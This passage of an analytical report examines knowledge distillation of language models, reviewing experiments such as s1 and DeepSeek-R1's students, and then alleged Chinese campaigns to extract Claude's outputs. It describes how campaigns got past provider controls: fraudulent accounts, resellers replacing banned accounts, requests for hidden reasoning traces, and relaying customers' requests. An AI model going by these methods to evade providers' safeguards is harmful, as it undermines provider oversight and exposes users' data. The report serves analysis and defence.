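Three experiments indicate how much text this training takes. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues used up to 150 million tokens to imitate ChatGPT. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected about 59,000 reasoning traces from a Google model and trained a student model on 1,000 of them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained six student models on 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens. The table converts these amounts to bytes, at about four bytes per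 token. Its last column shows how long the assumed service with 100 million users takes to send out the same amount of uncompressed text.

| Text | Tokens | Size | Share of a 3.6 TB file | Equivalent customer traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 traces used in s1 | 4.7 million | 19 MB | 0.0005% | Half a second |
| Largest ChatGPT set | 150 million | 0.6 GB | 0.02% | 17 seconds |
| All traces collected for s1 | 210 million | 0.85 GB | 0.02% | 24 seconds |
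| A billion tokens, for comparison | 1 billion | 4 GB | 0.1% | 2 minutes |
| Examples for DeepSeek's students | 4.3 billion | 17 GB | 0.5% | 8 minutes |

Muennighoff and colleagues had to collect 59,000 traces from Google's servers to choose the often-quoted 1,000 examples. DeepSeek also generated more than it kept. These volumes are still tiny compared with a weight file. At Kimi K3's launch price for output, a billion tokens would cost $15,000.

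Whether a few gigabytes of text are worth having depends on what the student learns from them.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

By spring 2023, several groups had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues tested this claim with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 conversations users had shared on a website, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. They gathered it all without using OpenAI's API, so OpenAI could not have stopped them by closing an account.

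About 70 crowdworkers compared the best student's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the student's answers as equal or better. But the students did no better than the original open models on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, and some scores fell. Starting from a larger open model improved the results, while adding more of ChatGPT's text did not.

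The students had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student did too 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the same model before it was trained on ChatGPT's answers. A second answer from ChatGPT was a list about as often as the student's. In one example, ChatGPT and a student each explained the difference between two methods of reinforcement learning, a way of training models by trial and error. The student's answer had the same layout and confident tone as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

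Gudibande and colleagues had more success imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers about the kind of facts found in Wikipedia, trained student models on those alone, and tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

| Student | Before training | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
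| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so narrow imitation closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger student and ChatGPT. Six thousand examples can't have contained the answers to most of the test questions, so the student probably learned mainly to retrieve facts it already had and to state them briefly. This fits the view of Gudibande and colleagues that models get most of their ability from pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches them to use it.

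They concluded that imitation posed little threat to companies with much stronger base models, but a greater one to companies whose main advantage was their fine-tuning data. They warned that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It had trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems whose answers a program could check. It then fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on text written mostly by an unfinished version of R1. About three-quarters of the examples contained reasoning. For those, DeepSeek had the unfinished R1 attempt each problem several times and kept only the correct attempts.

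The table gives the students' scores on two mathematics tests, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, and on the science test GPQA Diamond. The scores for R1 itself come from the comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
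| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o, a leading commercial model of 2024, on both mathematics tests but scored far below it on a graduate-level science test. The science test requires a lot of knowledge as well as reasoning, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters can store relatively little knowledge. The 32-billion-parameter student came within about seven points of R1 on AIME, though R1 has 671 billion parameters.

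DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model without a teacher, using only reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0 on AIME, 25.6 points below the distilled student, and also did worse on the other tests. For a model of this size, training on R1's text therefore helped more than extensive reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek trained the students under favourable conditions, because it owned the teacher and had its complete reasoning traces, which most closed providers now hide. It reported results mainly for mathematics, science and self-contained programming problems, so the scores do not show how much of R1's ability in writing, conversation or general knowledge the students acquired.

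### A thousand worked examples

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted to know how few examples a student model needed. They collected questions from 16 sources, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model answer them. At the time, Google's API returned the reasoning trace along with the answer. They chose 1,000 difficult, well-formatted examples covering 50 subjects and used them to fine-tune a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

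One of the problems the student then solved illustrates what a model can learn from traces. Two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a pile, and whoever takes the last one wins. The problem asks how many starting piles, up to 2,024 tokens, let the second player force a win. The student worked through small piles and found that the second player wins with 2, 5, 7, 10 and 12 tokens. The gaps between these numbers alternate between three and two, and the student used this pattern to count 809 such piles. The solution requires the habit of trying small cases and looking for a pattern, rather than knowledge of an obscure fact.

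| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Student after 1,000 examples | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Gemini teacher | 60.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

The choice of examples mattered more than the number. A student model trained on 1,000 examples picked at random scored 36.7 on AIME. One trained on all 59,000 scored 53.3, only one question better than the student trained on 1,000 selected examples.

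Only 53.6% of the 1,000 example traces reached the correct answer. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they wanted to teach a way of reasoning rather than a set of solutions. They suggest that Qwen had already learned to solve such problems reasonably well during pretraining, and that the examples "activated" this ability. This remains a hypothesis, but it would explain how 19 MB of text with so many wrong answers could raise the score so much.

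### Measuring how much of the advantage a student gains

A student's final score doesn't tell us how much it got from the teacher, because it may have been good already. A better measure is the share of the teacher's lead that the student gained:

share gained = (student after − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before)

AIME 2024 has 30 questions. In the s1 experiment, the Qwen model solved 8 before training and 15 afterwards, and the teacher solved 18:

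share gained = (15 − 8) ÷ (18 − 8) = 70%

Muennighoff and colleagues raised the student's score to 17 by making it continue reasoning when it was about to stop. That would bring the share to 90%, but the teacher did not get the same help. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that distilled and undistilled models can show the same pattern of improvement with longer reasoning. Therefore, 70% is the fairer measure of what the student learned from the teacher.

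Even this figure is rough, because one more correct answer would change the share by ten percentage points. The result also depends on the test. On the 2025 edition of AIME, the same student scored 26.7, a little over half its 2024 score. A second student, trained on R1's answers to the same 1,000 questions, scored 56.7 on the 2024 edition and 50.0 on the 2025 one, so the gap between the two students was much wider on the newer test.

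By the formula, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student gained a different share of R1's lead in each subject: 86% on AIME 2024, 77% on MATH-500 and 58% on GPQA Diamond. These figures use the s1 study's Qwen scores as an approximate starting point. The AIME figure depends heavily on who ran the test. A later table by Muennighoff and colleagues gives the student a score of 58.3 instead of 72.6, which would reduce the share to 60%.

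A study to measure this would test the teacher and the student under the same conditions, with several hundred questions written after both models were trained. It would cover subjects the training examples left out, to see whether the student's new ability was general or narrow. It would also need a second student trained with similar effort but without the teacher's answers, as in DeepSeek's comparison with reinforcement learning. Otherwise the measured share would include improvements the student could have made without them.

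### Why the later students did better

The 2023 and 2025 results conflict less than they seem to, because Gudibande and colleagues also found that narrow imitation worked, and the later studies concentrated on narrow skills. But the later student models improved far more, for three likely reasons.

Their base models were much stronger. The Qwen model in the s1 study could already solve 84% of the MATH-500 problems before it saw any of Gemini's traces. The largest model in the 2023 study had 13 billion parameters and was much weaker in general, so it had less existing ability for fine-tuning to draw out. Gudibande and colleagues had predicted this after finding that a better base model helped more than additional ChatGPT text.

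The teachers' text was also more informative. ChatGPT's answers in 2023 mostly gave conclusions and short explanations, while the later traces included false starts, checks and corrections. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) found that distilled models used more logical connectors, tried several approaches more often and monitored their own progress more often than base models or models trained by reinforcement learning alone. A student can apply such habits to problems that none of its examples covered, whereas learning a single fact helps with few other questions.

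Finally, a program can check answers to mathematics and programming problems. This let DeepSeek discard incorrect attempts, and it makes progress easy to measure. Checking was not essential in the s1 study, where nearly half the answers were wrong, so it may matter less than the base model and the traces. It is unknown how much each factor contributed, because no single experiment varied all three.

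Broad knowledge is the hardest thing to copy from a model's answers, so the amount of knowledge in a frontier model gives it some protection against this kind of copying. A student model needs at least one example containing each fact it lacks, and a frontier model contains a vast number of facts. Gudibande and colleagues estimated that matching ChatGPT broadly from a weak base model would take a dataset approaching the size of the pretraining data. A trillion tokens would take up about 4 TB, as much as the weight file.

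### Limits set by the student

A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured this with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They trained the students from scratch on the teachers' full probabilities, and measured how well each student predicted ordinary web text. Their formula has this general form:

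student's error = teacher's error + imitation gap

The imitation gap shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, and would disappear for a student with no limit on either. But it grows if the teacher becomes too good for the student to imitate. Beyond some point, the gap grows faster than the teacher's own error falls, so a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The formula predicted the students' errors to within about 1%.

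Two teachers with the same error were equally useful to a student, even if one was much larger. This is another reason not to treat the size of the teacher's file as a measure of what a student needs from it.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that, with enough data and computing power, a model trained on ordinary text always did at least as well as a distilled one of the same size. Distillation was more efficient only when the student's training budget was limited and the teacher already existed or had other uses. An API customer is in that position because another company has already paid to train the teacher.

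A developer with little computing power therefore has the most to gain from training on another model's answers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But having less computing power also limits the size of the student model that a developer can train and run.

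The scaling laws apply only loosely to API customers, who fine-tune an existing model on text instead of training a new one on probabilities. A poorly matched teacher can harm a student trained this way. Muennighoff and colleagues tried Claude 3.7 as a teacher for their 1,000 questions and got a worse student than with R1, though they did not publish the scores.

The post *why does off model sft degrade capabilities*, on the forum LessWrong, examined such losses more closely. ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning, the training on examples described above.) Students lost ability after training on another model's ordinary chat replies. The trend in the data implied a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally capable, which suggests that a weak teacher is not the only cause. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher were harder for the student to predict than the teacher's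 chat replies but did much less damage, so unpredictable text alone does not explain the loss either.

Collecting many answers does not guarantee a better model. A rival has to find a teacher model, a student model and a set of examples that work together, and test the result. Failed attempts use up money and time, but the rival can try again on its own computers with text it has already collected.

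### Software agents

Long tasks, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program, need a different kind of training text. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as a task description followed by a trajectory, which is a record of each action the teacher took, such as opening a file or running a test, and its result. The student learns to predict the teacher's next action from everything before it.

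A trajectory mixes useful strategy with details that matter only to one task. In an example from *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026), a coding agent first makes too broad a change to a program, then finds a smaller one that works. The lesson for other tasks is to narrow the fix and test it. A student model trained to copy the whole trajectory also learns to predict the file names and the abandoned change, which are of no use in other tasks.

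The student also has to cope with its own mistakes. In a mathematics problem it can often go back and try again, but an agent that edits the wrong file has changed the situation for every later step. It soon faces situations the teacher never encountered, where the teacher's examples give little guidance. *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) tested how much individual decisions matter by replacing one of the student's actions with the teacher's. The replacement improved the outcome in about 31% of trajectories when made at a point where the two models strongly disagreed, but in only 6% when made at a random point. A few decisions therefore account for much of the teacher's advantage, and a plain recording of the teacher's actions does not show which ones they are.

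*SWE-OPD* (2026) reports a direct test on coding tasks. The student was Qwen3.5-9B, and the teacher was the larger Qwen3.6-27B. Training the student on the teacher's trajectories for a set of 5,000 tasks made it worse on all three benchmarks:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 57.9 | 35.9 | 43.0 |
| Change after training on trajectories | −3.1 | −1.4 | −2.5 |

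This was a weak version of the method, because it did not filter out the trajectories in which the teacher had failed. The researchers expected such a filter to recover part of the loss but did not test it. The student was also a recent model that could already do many of the tasks, so it had less to gain from imitation than an untrained one.

The same study had better results with on-policy distillation, in which the student attempts the task itself and the teacher scores the tokens the student wrote. This gives the student guidance on the situations its own mistakes create. Results depended on the details, and one version that helped Qwen models made training collapse for a GLM model. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), developers of frontier models now routinely use on-policy distillation alongside the older kind to train their own models.

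On-policy distillation of this kind needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student generates. A developer can compute these for its own models, and anyone can compute them for an open-weight model. Customers of closed models generally cannot get them, so they have to distill from recorded trajectories, which did worse in this test.

Recorded trajectories from a closed model can still shape a student's behaviour. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model trained on its trajectories. The student used every type of action that the teacher used, but its choices were more repetitive. Its successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use and its failed attempts shared 19.3%, a small difference that suggests closely copying the teacher's procedure was not the key to success. As with the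 copies of ChatGPT in 2023, a student can pick up a teacher's habits but not the judgement that makes them work.

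## Distillation campaigns against frontier models

Anthropic and three American government agencies say that Chinese developers have trained models on the answers of American models, without permission and on a far larger scale than any published experiment. Nearly all the public evidence comes from the accusers. It is fairly detailed about who sent requests and how many they sent, but includes little about how much the resulting models improved.

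### Anthropic's first accusation

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for over 150,000, or about 1% of the total.

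The developers reached Claude through resellers, which run large numbers of accounts and replace any that a provider bans. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with requests from unrelated customers.

According to Anthropic, all three campaigns targeted programming, tool use and working as an agent, the skills that most set Claude apart. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, which produces the kind of signal that reinforcement learning needs. A single request from such a campaign looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which looks suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

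Anthropic said it had identified the companies "with high confidence" from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot AI's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic has described its records accurately, they are good evidence that the companies used Claude, but Anthropic published its conclusions without the records.

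### The September threat report

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation. It said that people affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. The September report accuses seven Chinese developers in all. The daily averages in the table are approximate.

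| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| SenseTime | – | No count | – |
| MiniMax | – | No count | – |

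The five counts total about 190 million exchanges. They exclude exchanges that Anthropic didn't detect and text that developers bought. SenseTime, for example, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, to collect customers' prompts and the models' responses.

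Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic says Alibaba sought Claude's reasoning traces, which Anthropic normally hides, and used them to help train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Qwen. Anthropic does not mention Qwen3.8, which Alibaba released in August.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to the number of training examples. Zhipu (known as Z.ai outside China) held more than 3 million exchanges with Claude over ten days in June, mostly to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems and research model architecture. This ordinary engineering help can speed up a rival's work even if none of Claude's text is used to train the rival's model.

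Moonshot AI and DeepSeek also allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Some of the requests contained working passwords and internal company code. Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot AI had told its customers.

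A company that relays requests gets the teacher model's full ability immediately, without training a student model. But it loses that ability as soon as the provider cuts off its access, unless it has saved the answers to train on, as Anthropic says both companies did.

### The agencies' advisory

On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, and says they extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It describes much the same access routes as Anthropic's report, plus premium subscriptions that teams of developers shared.

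The agencies went further than Anthropic on one point. They said the scale and sophistication of the campaigns show that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development, rather than a supplement to it.

For DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the advisory lists the American models they used and the skills they sought, but not the number of exchanges or how much their models gained. Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. The advisory says that DeepSeek drew on twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, which it released in December 2024 and January 2025. Two of the listed models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after both DeepSeek releases and after the period the advisory gives. Only the older GPT-4 models on the list existed when R1 came out.

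The agencies may have had later versions in mind. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, and V3.2 was released late enough to have been trained on outputs from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If so, most of the list is not evidence of how DeepSeek built the original R1, although the advisory says separately that distillation contributed to it.

Moonshot AI could have done some fine-tuning of Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5, but it didn't have time to pretrain the 2.8-trillion-parameter model on them. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model, on a large scale. The advisory repeats this and says that Moonshot AI used "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. But Axios' *China just erased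 America's AI lead* (2026) dates Fable 5 to June, and Moonshot AI released K3 on 16 July. That left at most about six weeks to collect the answers and train on them.

Anthropic's own report doesn't clearly support the claim either. It says only one of its distillation cases involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. The only developer it describes as trying to distil Fable is Zhipu, which gave up. It also says most of the customer requests Moonshot AI relayed went to Opus, an older line of models. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic did not publish.

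### How the accused replied

None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. After Anthropic's September report, Moonshot AI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry sent outside office hours, according to the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026).

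DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation that it trained R1 on OpenAI's output. In the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, it said it had not intentionally included text generated by OpenAI's models in the last stage of pretraining V3, the base model for R1. It acknowledged that web pages it had collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 could have learned from them indirectly. The denial does not cover Claude or anything DeepSeek did in 2026.

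The Chinese government has replied more often and more broadly. In July, responding to the accusations over Kimi K3, the commerce ministry said that the Americans had no actual evidence, that Chinese models now follow American ones too closely for copying to explain them, and that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the advisory, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Neither ministry addressed what particular companies had done.

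The ministry's point about timing has some force for Fable 5 and K3, because so little time passed between them. It is weaker as a general defence, because a developer that can switch half its traffic to a new model within a day, as Anthropic says MiniMax did, can start learning from that model almost immediately. If American companies distil Chinese models too, the complaint may be hypocritical, but that has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

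Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, found the public reaction to Anthropic's February accusation notably sceptical. Many people replied that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries.

Anthropic's interests are a better reason for caution. It competes with the companies it accuses, and its February post argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. When the US government accused Moonshot AI in July, several researchers objected that it had offered no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Anthropic has since published dates, counts and case descriptions. Its critics could dispute these in detail if the accused companies released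 their own records.

### How much data left

Anthropic published the number of exchanges but not their length. Suppose each of Alibaba's 151 million answers was 2,000 tokens long:

151 million × 2,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 1.2 TB

That is a third of the assumed 3.6 TB weight file. The answers could also have been longer. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert guessed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when discussing the February figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The last column of the table compares the average flow over three months with the 3 TB of text that the assumed service sends its 100 million users each day.

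| Tokens per answer | Total tokens | Size | Share of a 3.6 TB file | Share of daily traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 300 billion | 1.2 TB | 34% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 trillion | 6 TB | 170% | 2% |
| 25,000 | 3.8 trillion | 15 TB | 420% | 5% |

The figures in the bottom rows are probably too high for outgoing data, because when an agent works on a program, much of the text in an exchange is code and tool results that the customer sends in.

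Even at the highest estimate, Alibaba's campaign would be hard to spot by volume alone, because the answers it received were part of the provider's normal traffic, which an egress limit has to let through. At 2,000 tokens each, all 151 million answers would equal about ten hours of the assumed service's output.

Claude's answers hold different information from its weight file, and a terabyte of answers may demonstrate the same few skills many times, so Alibaba did not acquire a third of Claude by collecting them.

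At 2,000 tokens per answer, Alibaba collected about 70 times as much text from Claude as DeepSeek used to train its six R1 students. That would still be much less than the data used for pretraining. Alibaba trained even the small Qwen2-7B on 7 trillion tokens, and 300 billion is about 4% of that. Unless the answers were much longer than assumed, Alibaba must have got most of its models' training text elsewhere, but Claude's answers could have made up a large part of the fine-tuning data.

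### How much ability moved

The agencies infer from the scale of distillation that it is important. This inference is weak because a developer may collect a lot of text and gain little from it, as the experiments with coding agents showed.

Lambert called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February figures negligible, enough for a small experiment. He took Moonshot AI and MiniMax more seriously. He guessed that together they had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he had worked on. He thought that much text could meaningfully improve a model after pretraining. But he didn't consider it crucial to the companies' progress, because adding another model's answers to a training pipeline is a research problem and often fails.

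Lambert's other main doubt concerns reinforcement learning, which developers of the best models now use heavily. The student model has to generate its own attempts at each task, which takes most of the computing power, and a teacher's answers cannot replace those attempts. So a company that distils Claude still needs its own chips and training systems. Lambert judged from the Chinese developers' published research that their training systems were excellent.

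Teacher models can help with the rest of the process, however. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and Zhipu had it write tasks, solutions and tests. Reinforcement learning requires tasks and a reliable way to score attempts at them, and both are expensive to produce. The student's developer still has to provide the computing power, but the teacher can do some of the skilled work.

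Parts of Lambert's assessment are also out of date. The September report attributes 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days, about 80 times the 150,000 he dismissed. Even at 2,000 tokens each, they would contain 24 billion tokens, more than the Olmo 3 set. And even 150,000 exchanges could have mattered. In the s1 experiment, a thousand well-chosen examples nearly doubled a student model's score on AIME, though that model had no previous training in long reasoning, whereas DeepSeek's models had plenty.

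Anthropic has published only a summary of evidence that would help settle the matter. It says that in its own research, distillation produced "significant uplift" in programming, reasoning and agent work with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also says a distilled model can become more useful for dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the answers it learns from contain little about either, because better reasoning helps with everything. If that is right, refusing dangerous questions does not fully prevent a provider's answers from giving other models dangerous abilities. Anthropic has not published the size of the gains, the models it trained or the tests it used, so outsiders cannot judge how well the result applies to a developer like Alibaba.

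Others who take the campaigns seriously are also unsure of their effect. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman called for sanctions against the companies but acknowledged that the amount of ability transferred is "unclear and disputed". According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios wrote in an April memo that distilled models do not match the originals' full performance.

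On the published evidence, "critical core" is an overstatement for the models as a whole. It could fairly describe how some of these companies taught their models to work as agents, but nobody has shown that it does.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

If distillation were transferring a lot of ability, one might expect to see it in how far Chinese models trail American ones. The size of that gap depends on the test. The table gives several estimates from 2026, most of them produced by the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the centre's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI (2026) gives its results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The estimate for Kimi K3 is the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's judgement in *On Kimi K3*.

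| Chinese model | What the estimate covers | Comparable American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April | Overall ability | – | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, released in June | Overall ability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, released in June | Hacking and cyber defence | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| Kimi K3, released in July | Overall ability | – | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

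The gap between open and closed models seems to have narrowed over the past year. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, compared with six to ten through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

Kimi K3's performance was uneven. Axios reported that it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its cyber skills were "significantly below" those of the newest leading models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the shortfall. A model trained on another model's answers would tend to be strong where that model answers freely and weak where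 it refuses. But a model would have a similar profile if its developer had put most of its own effort into front-end coding.

Relayed requests complicate these comparisons. If a company's chatbot passes some questions to Claude, anyone testing the chatbot is partly testing Claude. As 林 points out, a tester has to know which model produced each answer. Testers can avoid the problem by downloading the open weights and running the model themselves.

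### Why the gap does not measure distillation

The longest comparison comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation. In October 2026, SCSP published an interactive guide to its report on the campaigns, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The guide gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude by four Chinese companies. This is less than a quarter of the 190 million in the September report because it uses Anthropic's figures from February and June.

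SCSP tracks the gap using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests into one score. The figures up to November 2025 are approximate because they were read from a chart.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | – | – | 26 points |
| January 2025 | 142 | 139 | 3 points |
| November 2025 | – | – | 9 points |
| Mid-2026 | 163 (Claude Fable 5) | 158 (Kimi K3) | 5 points |

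Nearly all the narrowing happened before February 2025, and the agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024". During 2025, when they say distillation was under way at several companies, the gap tripled. This is the opposite of what we would expect if distillation simply narrowed the gap, but it doesn't show that distillation had no effect. Some Chinese developers may have started earlier than the agencies know, and text from ChatGPT was circulating freely by 2023. The gap might also have grown wider in 2025 without the campaigns.

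SCSP itself warns that "convergence does not establish causation". Between January 2025 and mid-2026, the best Chinese score rose by 19 points and the best American score by 21. The gap between them depends as much on how fast American developers improved their models as on what Chinese developers did. It would be the same whether the whole 19-point rise came from the Chinese companies' own work or half of it came from distilling Claude.

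Those companies have also done a lot of their own work. Kimi K3 has a more efficient design than earlier open models and is much larger. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's largest model, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Larger models generally score higher if their developers can afford to train them properly, wherever the fine-tuning data came from. In *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation*, Lambert concluded in July that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree", but this was before Anthropic attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot AI.

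Mowshowitz was more willing to blame distillation, and thought K3 had clearly learned from Claude, probably from Fable. He still found it "nothing close to the whole story". He noted that K3's preliminary score on the Epoch index fell exactly on the trend set by earlier Chinese models. A sudden large benefit from Fable's answers should have lifted K3 above that trend, whereas a steady benefit from distilling one American model after another would already be part of it.

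Developers can also choose training data that raises a model's scores on well-known tests more than its usefulness. Lambert and Mowshowitz suspect Chinese companies of doing this. It would make the gap look smaller than it is, whether or not the companies also use distillation.

Wildeford and Bearman argue that if Chinese companies' progress depends partly on American models, a small gap between Chinese and American models overstates what those companies could do alone. They compare this with the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The comparison holds only if distillation accounts for a large share of that progress, which is disputed.

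Measuring distillation's share directly would require training Kimi K3 or Qwen twice with the same computing power and effort, once with Claude's answers and once without. Only the companies could run this comparison, and they have not published one.

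## Defences that limit what answers give away

A developer can earn money from a model without sending its weights to customers, so an egress limit on the weights withholds nothing customers need. The developer does have to send them answers, and any defence that makes those answers less useful for training a rival's student model may also make them less useful to honest customers.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who asks a model to prove a theorem. A rival collecting training data might send the same request. If the provider left out some steps of the proof, the rival's student model would learn less, but the researcher would have to fill in the gaps.

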